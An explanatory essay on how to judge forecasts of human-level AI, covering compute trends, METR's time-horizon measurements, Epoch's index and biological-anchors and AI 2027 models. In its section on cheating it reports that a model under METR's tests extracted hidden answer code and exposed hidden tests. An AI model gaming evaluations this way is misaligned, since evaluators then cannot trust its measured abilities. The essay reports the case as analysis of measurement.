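Cheaper hardware explains only part of this growth. If computing per dollar doubles every 16 months, a fixed budget buys about 1.7 times as much computing each year as the year before. Most of the rest comes from bigger budgets. Epoch estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. With a fixed budget, a tenfold increase in computation would take more than four years, compared with about a year and a half at the recent pace. Extending the recent curve therefore requires forecasting investors' behaviour as well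 as technology.

Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, would probably be feasible by 2030. The tightest physical limits were electricity and the supply of advanced chips, and developers would also have to be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. In another 2024 study, Epoch projected that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They can also train on images or AI-generated text, but it is uncertain how well these would replace new human writing.

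Heavy investment is only weak evidence that HLMI is near. Sarma and colleagues count it as useful evidence because investors lose money if they are wrong, but investors could make a lot of money from AI that falls far short of HLMI.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, partly because companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning cheaply for long. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful answers. It began as a small share of the cost of training, so early expansions added little to the total. Suppose training a model to predict text costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Expanding reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. The next tenfold expansion raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100.

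One reply to Ord is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, so ability can rise faster than spending. Another is that companies will be able to afford the larger bills if AI systems earn enough money, or avoid them if the systems do enough of the research themselves. Ord's arithmetic is hard to dispute as long as methods stay the same, but his date is less secure because it depends on how quickly methods and revenues improve.

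### Objections to Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil claims that his law covers evolution and technology in general, and he supports it with a list of milestones that get closer together, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* suggests that he picked examples that fit. In the book, he answers this kind of objection by plotting 15 lists of milestones from different sources, which show a similar acceleration. But those lists probably share a bias, because people know more about recent events and divide them more finely.

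The suspicion looks justified for technologies in general. The cost of American milk fell by about 2% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, and the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years. The objection is much weaker against the forecast for computing, because computer hardware was among the fastest-improving technologies in the same data.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves objected to the software half of the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They described a "complexity brake," in which each further step in understanding the brain takes more work because scientists find more special cases as they learn more. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be so complicated, because the genome that specifies it contains little information and the brain repeats the same patterns many times. Moravec had made a similar point about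 the genome in 1998.

The genome argument limits how complicated the initial design can be, but it doesn't show how long people will take to work it out. Kurzweil's evidence on speed was that the resolution of brain scans and the amount of brain data were doubling about every year. AI Impacts points out that he never used this to estimate how many years the software would take. The builders of today's language models mostly avoided the problem by training large networks on text instead of copying the brain. That weakens Allen and Greaves's objection, but it also means Kurzweil's main explanation of where the software would come from was wrong.

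The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (first circulated in 2015). He reasoned that if machines were about to take over production, productivity growth should be speeding up and a rising share of income should be going to the owners of capital, especially computers and software. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. But his data predate large language models, and a technology that can't yet replace workers may have little effect on the statistics until shortly before it can. His tests are therefore better evidence against a takeover already under way in the 2010s than against one in the 2030s.

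### What hardware extrapolation got right about the 2020s

Moravec's price forecast has held up well. His graph implied that a billion FLOP/s would cost about $1 18 years after he drew it, and Grace (2015) estimated the actual price at $3. In 2020, Carlsmith's $10,000 chip already ran at about the speed that Moravec forecast for $1,000 by 2030, although instructions and FLOPs aren't quite the same unit. For him to be right, prices had only to fall tenfold in ten years, or halve every three years.

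Moravec was also right about how people would use the hardware. He expected learning to replace hand-written programs as computers got faster, with big machines learning under supervision and their owners copying the result to many smaller ones. AI companies now train and distribute models in much this way. He also got part of the order in which machines would gain human skills right. He compared these skills to a landscape flooded by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. The researchers' forecasts were too late for mathematics and too early for laundry, as this picture would suggest. But Moravec also put social interaction on a peak, and chatbots could converse fluently while folding laundry was still hard for robots.

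The same hardware record is evidence against predicting that human-level AI will arrive when computers match the brain's computing power. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That was above Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, but no one had software that could make it do everything a person can.

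## Judging an extrapolation of measured abilities

Forecasters can predict what machines will be able to do by extrapolating test results instead of computing power. A single benchmark is rarely much use for this, because models go from poor to near-perfect scores so quickly. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation published ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which the leading models scored a few per cent. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. Nobody could extend that trend for another year, because scores stop at 100% and scores on a harder successor aren't comparable with the old ones.

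A high test score can also be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had overtaken people on a reading-comprehension benchmark, but the same models were still useless for most tasks.

Benchmark scores rise quickly partly because of how designers choose the questions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out that the makers of several benchmarks kept only questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Scores on such a test start low, and a new model with different weaknesses can do much better without being much more capable.

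Kwa and colleagues, most of whom worked at METR, wanted a scale that had no top score and could cover both very weak and very strong models, so they chose the time a skilled person needs to complete a task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a three-second task, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task it writes a program that converts data from one format to another, and in an eight-hour task it makes a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.
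2. They paid professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. They ran each model on each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
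5. They plotted the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The curve in the fourth step has this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimates are about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. A *β* of 0.6 reproduces both, and gives these chances:

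| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |
| 167 hours | 17% |

METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the last two rows come from the shape of the curve alone.

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work unattended, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies from one 12-hour task to another, so it isn't even on each of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new results, reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

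### Extending the line to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to a horizon of 167 hours, the time a person works in a month. They reasoned that new employees start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn a job as an employee does. In their data the horizon doubled every 207 days, and their central estimate for reaching 167 hours was mid-2029.

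Estimated doubling times have since shortened. METR (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 tasks in January and reported doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. News reports often give four months, which is close to the middle figure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) wrongly attributes the four-month figure to the original plot.

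Going from 12 hours to 167 hours at a 50% success rate takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, and going from 70 minutes to 167 hours at an 80% success rate takes 7.2. The table shows how long these doublings would take, starting from February 2026. It uses the same doubling times for both success rates because Kwa and colleagues found that the doubling time was almost the same (207 days at 50% and 204 at 80%).

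| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months (January 2027) | 21 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 29 months (mid-2028) |
| 196 days | 2 years (February 2028) | 46 months (December 2029) |

The dates are almost three years apart, although they all come from one organisation's data on one kind of work. The reader has to decide whether the recent or the long-run pace is the better guide, and whether a system that fails half its month-long projects is good enough. None of these dates is a forecast of HLMI, which covers every task, not just software.

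One new model can change the result of an extrapolation. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours. Starting from that figure with a four-month doubling time moves the 80% date from mid-2028 to about the beginning of 2028. But when METR added the model, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

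### How far off the starting point could be

Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours has a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on such figures: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." With a four-month doubling time, horizons would reach a working month 20 months after Opus 4.6 if its true horizon were 5 hours, and 5 months after it if its true horizon were 66 hours.

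The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models find hard. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. A model that solves most of the long tasks could have a horizon just beyond them or far beyond. In its February progress report, 11 months after the original study came out, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

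The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a quarter, and tested how much other choices in its analysis mattered. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because one curve has to fit both short and long tasks. A few careless failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

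METR also recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, because those may have been in models' training data. Most models' horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell to just over 7 hours. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

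The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to include some whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. If horizons double every four months, a 40% cut would delay the forecast by only about three months.

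The slope of the line is more trustworthy than any single point on it, because most errors affect all the models alike. This is also METR's best answer to Witkin's complaint, in *Against the METR graph*, that it based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. If METR's professionals were so slow that every horizon was ten times too long, the doubling time would stay the same, and the forecast date for month-long tasks would be 13 months later (3.3 doublings at four months each). Witkin concludes that the graph "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. That is too strong a criticism of the slope, though it is a fair one of treating the 12-hour figure as precise.

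In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) concedes that misjudging the lengths of long tasks in particular would affect the slope. The researchers could then be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025, a point raised by a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Only timing more people on the tasks can rule this out, and that is expensive. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR author wrote that the team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

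### Whether each doubling is equally hard

A straight line on METR's chart means steady progress only if going from 3 minutes to 30 is as hard for a model as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), tested this by using METR's data to estimate how a task's difficulty for models depends on the time it takes humans, without assuming that the relationship is a straight line. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Within that range, a small improvement could therefore multiply a model's horizon several times.

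Most of the recent fast growth came after the flat range, so that range probably did not exaggerate the speed-up much. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) to 40 minutes (o1, December 2024), doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6 it doubled about every three and a half months, in a range where Nguyen and Fithian find that longer tasks are harder. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon is only 5 hours, growth was faster in the second period than in the first.

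Apparent progress depends on the success rate chosen. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was a record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. METR explains that its formula has too few adjustable numbers to fit both ends of the curve separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon.

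For many uses, even an 80% success rate is too low. METR writes that some work is worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length, and almost none of them could contain errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score 99%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

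### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The model's measured time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

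| How METR counts cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed 167 hours by the last count, but by the first it was still 3.9 doublings short, slightly further away than Opus 4.6 had been in February.

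METR's usual rule makes sense for a customer, who wants the work done rather than a way around the test. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that finds a shortcut might also have completed the task without it. Leaving the attempts out removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It used the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Because METR relied on the trend to interpret the measurement, this model can't serve as independent evidence for the trend.

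### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that can mark the result. They don't involve colleagues, and a mistake rarely has consequences. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but had improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that models are less capable at real work than the chart shows, but are improving at it at a similar rate.

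Some of the lag comes from the choice of people to time. When METR tried its method on real tasks from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours may therefore take an experienced employee between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found them about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons double every four months in all three areas, screen tasks are about two years behind the other two.

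Software benchmarks can overstate even the ability they are meant to measure. SWE-bench is a widely used set of real bug reports from public programming projects. Aleithan and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, checked the reports that a GPT-4 system had apparently solved. In about a third of them, the solution was in the bug report or the comments below it. In nearly another third, the system's fix passed only because the tests were too weak to catch a wrong answer. Without these cases, the system's success rate fell from 12.5% to 4%. The correct fixes are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

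The choice of benchmark can change the measured rate of progress as well as the level of ability. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of around 70 days when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over the same period. They think this is partly because the people who estimated the task times understated how long an outsider would need to fix the easiest bugs.

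A better way to find out whether AI is useful is to give it to people at work and measure the results. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 jobs on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose the jobs on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The models of the time had horizons of about an hour. A follow-up with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but METR didn't trust its estimate of the size because many programmers had held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. The first result is out of date as a measure of current tools, but it still shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

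Naam's critique uses internal data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their AI systems succeed at staff members' research tasks of different lengths. He calculates that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

The slowness of METR's contractors could explain much of that gap. If the employees work ten times as fast, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay each milestone by the time five doublings take, but a growing gap means the forecast growth rate is too high for real work.

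Staff at the company decide which tasks to give the AI, and they probably try harder ones as it improves, which would hold down the success rate in the company's records even if the systems were getting much better. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure himself to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. A company could determine how much its systems are improving by running every new model on the same sample of old research tasks.

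METR has started to test messier work itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

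One reason may be that companies train their models with reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A program can also check the answers to METR's original tasks, so the chart may mostly cover the kind of work on which AI is improving fastest.

### Exponential growth and S-shaped curves

Many things that grow exponentially at first later slow down and level off, following an S-curve. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Suppose a horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months. The table compares endless doubling with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 200 hours.

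| Months from now | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 15 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 49 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 113 hours |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | 167 hours |

After 16 months the two curves differ by 7%. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about the length they reach by then, and the upper end of METR's interval for it is 13 times the lower end. A measurement that noisy could not tell the curves apart, but the exponential reaches a working month (167 hours) after 30 months, while the S-curve takes 40. If its ceiling were 100 hours, the S-curve would still be at 14 hours after 16 months, but it would never reach a working month.

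METR says on its results page that it has seen no sign of growth slowing down, and that when researchers fit an S-curve to only the early part of the curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. Both points are right, and they are good reasons not to forecast a particular ceiling, but they don't show that growth has no ceiling.

Growth could also speed up. A system that can do any task a person can do, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite. METR accepts this argument but warns that there is little data on how growth would speed up.

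### A trend without a known cause

Some critics say that a trend is not evidence about the future unless somebody can explain what drives it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)* applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It found that the method was useful for describing the results but didn't explain why models fail more on problems that take humans longer. A different formula, in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans take, ranked the models in much the same way.

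The usual reply is that people who relied on trends have often predicted better than people who had a reason to think the trend was about to stop. In the 1970s, for example, engineers explained why chips couldn't shrink much further, but chips kept shrinking. In AI, Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. The model behind the first ChatGPT, released later that year, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and Opus 4.6's is more than a thousand times as long.

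METR's own trend line has had a fair test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. At the published doubling time of 207 days, the best model a year later should have reached 3.4 hours. Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, with a confidence interval that starts at 5 hours. The trend line therefore underestimated progress by nearly two doublings, and any forecast of a halt was badly wrong.

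Such examples are easy to find partly because people enjoy telling stories about failed sceptics. But trends do end. Airliners got faster for decades, then stopped around 1960, mainly because flying close to the speed of sound burns too much fuel. Nobody would have predicted this from the speeds alone, but understanding the fuel costs might have helped.

Knowing what causes a trend is therefore most useful for finding out what would break it. Much of the growth in AI's abilities has come with more training computation, which depends on budgets that can't keep rising at the recent rate for long. Kwa and colleagues expect slower growth in computation to slow the horizon's growth, and they expect training for longer tasks and AI's help with research to speed it up. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2027 has to assume only that these effects will roughly balance for another year, but extending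 it to 2035 requires the much bolder assumption that they will balance for nine.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation in another way, by combining many benchmarks into one score. To do this, it estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, and model B scores 60% on the hard one. Model A's two results show how much harder the second test is, so Epoch can compare model B with older models that took only the easy test.

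The index draws on far more tests than METR does, but its units have no everyday meaning. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. Nobody can say what a ten-point gain lets a model do, so a forecaster must first link the points to something else.

Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch found that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Under that rule, the horizon would double three times a year, or once every four months. The agreement with METR isn't independent confirmation, because the rule is based on METR's time horizons. The index also has any fault that its benchmarks share, such as a bias toward questions with checkable answers.

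Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and reported in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the same speedup applied to horizons, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months.

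Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reasons for caution. The index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later figure look better. METR thinks the true speed-up on well-defined tasks could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its rivals, which can't continue once a company is in the lead.

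### The claim that current systems lack something essential

Some researchers doubt that the trend in today's results will continue to human-level AI, because they think current systems lack something that further progress of the same kind won't supply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, makes the best-known version of this argument. Language models learn to predict text, but he thinks people and animals rely on an internal model of the physical world to predict the effects of their actions and to plan.

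LeCun has also argued that small errors build up. A model writes its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of 1,000 pieces stays on course 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 pieces does so about once in 22,000 attempts.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts by two models and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. METR's curves also don't fit a steady build-up of errors. If the chance of going wrong were constant per hour of work, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of nearly 4 hours at 80%, but Opus 4.6's is 70 minutes. It fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones, so length is only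 part of what makes a task hard for it.

At least one of LeCun's concrete claims was wrong. In an interview in early 2022, he said text alone would never teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year. His broader point about the physical world has held up better. METR's January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

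In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed, because the time a person needs is a strange measure of how hard a problem is for a machine. Counting the letters in a word takes a person seconds, yet models used to get it wrong. METR acknowledges a result that supports his objection. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, didn't predict whether the models would succeed.

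On METR's own tasks, though, Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for models quite well, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. Marcus's objection is therefore weak against the chart as a record of software tasks, but much stronger against applying the chart to other work.

His predictions have a mixed record. If the "wall" of 2022 meant that measured abilities would stop improving, he was wrong, though he could reply that much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and tools rather than from making the same models bigger. He was probably right in 2025 when he scoffed at a forecast that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks that take over an hour. The company records that Naam cites and METR's judgment tasks both support him, although the forecast never defined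 "a reasonable job".

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that models keep improving on benchmarks, but argue that benchmarks leave out much of what makes work difficult, that organisations need reliability more than occasional brilliance, and that people take decades to rearrange their work around a new technology. If they are right, even a correct extrapolation of METR's trend line would be a poor guide to when machines will replace workers.

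Their view implies that models should do much worse on open-ended work than on tasks a program can grade, and METR's November results fit that. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised, according to Newsroom America, and he welcomed the new tasks. The results would be stronger evidence for their view if he and Narayanan had said beforehand how large a gap they expected. It's too early to judge their forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy, but a few years in which companies routinely gave AI month-long projects would be strong evidence against it.

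## Judging a model built from many assumptions

A straight line through METR's time horizons makes no allowance for companies running short of money for computing, or for AI systems doing much of the research themselves. Some forecasters have built models that include such effects. Each addition makes a model more realistic, but it also requires another number, and often nobody has measured that number. Four checks help a reader judge the result:

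1. **List the assumptions.** These include the shapes of the curves as well as the numbers.
2. **Mark which ones somebody measured and which ones the forecaster guessed.** A number measured in one field and borrowed for another is partly a guess.
3. **Change them one at a time and see how far the date moves.** A guess that can move the date by ten years deserves the most attention.
4. **Compare the model's earlier output with events.** Use the version that the forecaster published at the time.

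### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Its "biological anchors" model forecasts transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes the economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

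The model starts with the brain and arrives at a date in five steps. The figures in the first two come from Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

1. A human-level system needs about 10¹⁶ operations a second to run, judging by estimates for the brain.
2. If each parameter accounts for about ten of those operations, the system has 10¹⁵ parameters, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.
3. Scaling laws from earlier machine-learning projects give the computation needed to train a model of that size.
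4. Spending, hardware prices and better algorithms determine how much *effective compute* developers have each year. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, effective compute doubles.
5. Transformative AI arrives when developers have as much effective compute as the training requires.

The training requirement was very uncertain. It depends on how far ahead the system has to plan, and Cotra tried lengths from seconds to years. She also considered a much larger target, all the computation animal brains performed over evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She then averaged the targets, weighting each by how plausible she found it. Her median date was around 2050.

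Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. One reason for the change was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon produce the rest. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

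Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He distrusted the brain-based targets and expected new ideas that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. He argued that if existing methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was useful for setting bounds on the date and wasn't meant to pinpoint it.

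The upper bound depends on the evolution target, which is the amount of computation evolution used. If developers could one day use that much, they could perhaps find intelligence by searching as evolution did. Lin objects in *Biological Anchors external review* that nobody knows how to define a set of designs that is practical to search and contains one that works. The lower bound looks doubtful too, because many forecasters' median dates are now so early that the model gave them less than a 10% chance.

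### Which of Cotra's numbers were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes most of the model's late date to its low estimate of algorithmic progress. He draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a successor model by Tom Davidson that added the effect of AI on AI research. Crox compared the growth rates in both models with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and hardware prices were close, but algorithms improved threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

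A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose transformative AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute used to train GPT-3, and growth in effective compute never slows. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growth rates | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Cotra's growth rates, ten times the training requirement | 3.6-fold | 23 |
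| Epoch's figure for physical computing only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Epoch's figure for algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both of Epoch's figures | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Critics argued at length about the brain-based requirement, but a tenfold error in it moves the predicted date by about two years, while correcting the assumption about algorithms moves it by nine.

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on a study of image recognition. The study found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't yet work on that goal directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like this image recognition task. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

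She also entered the figure as a single value instead of a range. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, pointed out that this made the model overconfident. A range that included threefold growth would have given early dates a much higher probability.

Crox found that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 when it uses Epoch's figures. Alexander treats this as a partial vindication, since 2030 matches current expectations. But AGI hasn't arrived, so the result shows only that the corrected model agrees with other forecasts. Even with the right figure in 2020, Cotra might not have published a date of 2030. She might have found the result implausible and adjusted another guess.

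### The *AI 2027* forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, came with a timelines model. The model forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning a system that does an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. The simpler of the model's two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons to the length it assumed such a system would need.

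*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examines the models' code. The table lists the main inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present time horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | Measured |
| Time to the next doubling | 4.5 months | Estimated from recent models |
| Chance that doublings keep getting shorter | About 40% | Guessed |
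| How much shorter each one gets | 10% | Guessed |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 1.5 months or 10 years, depending on the forecaster | Guessed |
| How much AI will speed up research | Rises as AI improves | Guessed |

The two guesses for the required horizon differ by a factor of 80. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, this shifts the predicted date by more than two years.

### When each doubling takes less time

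Growth is super-exponential when the doubling time itself shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. The time for *n* doublings is:

40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

The total stays below 40 months, ten times the length of the first doubling, however large *n* gets. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon.

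The next table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 211 months | 40 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 10 hours | 31 months | 22 months |

A system that starts at one second needs many more doublings than one that starts at an hour, but the extra doublings come at the end, when doublings are shortest (the 23rd takes 12 days). Starting out 3,600 times less capable therefore delays the date by only nine months, compared with almost four years if the doublings didn't get shorter.

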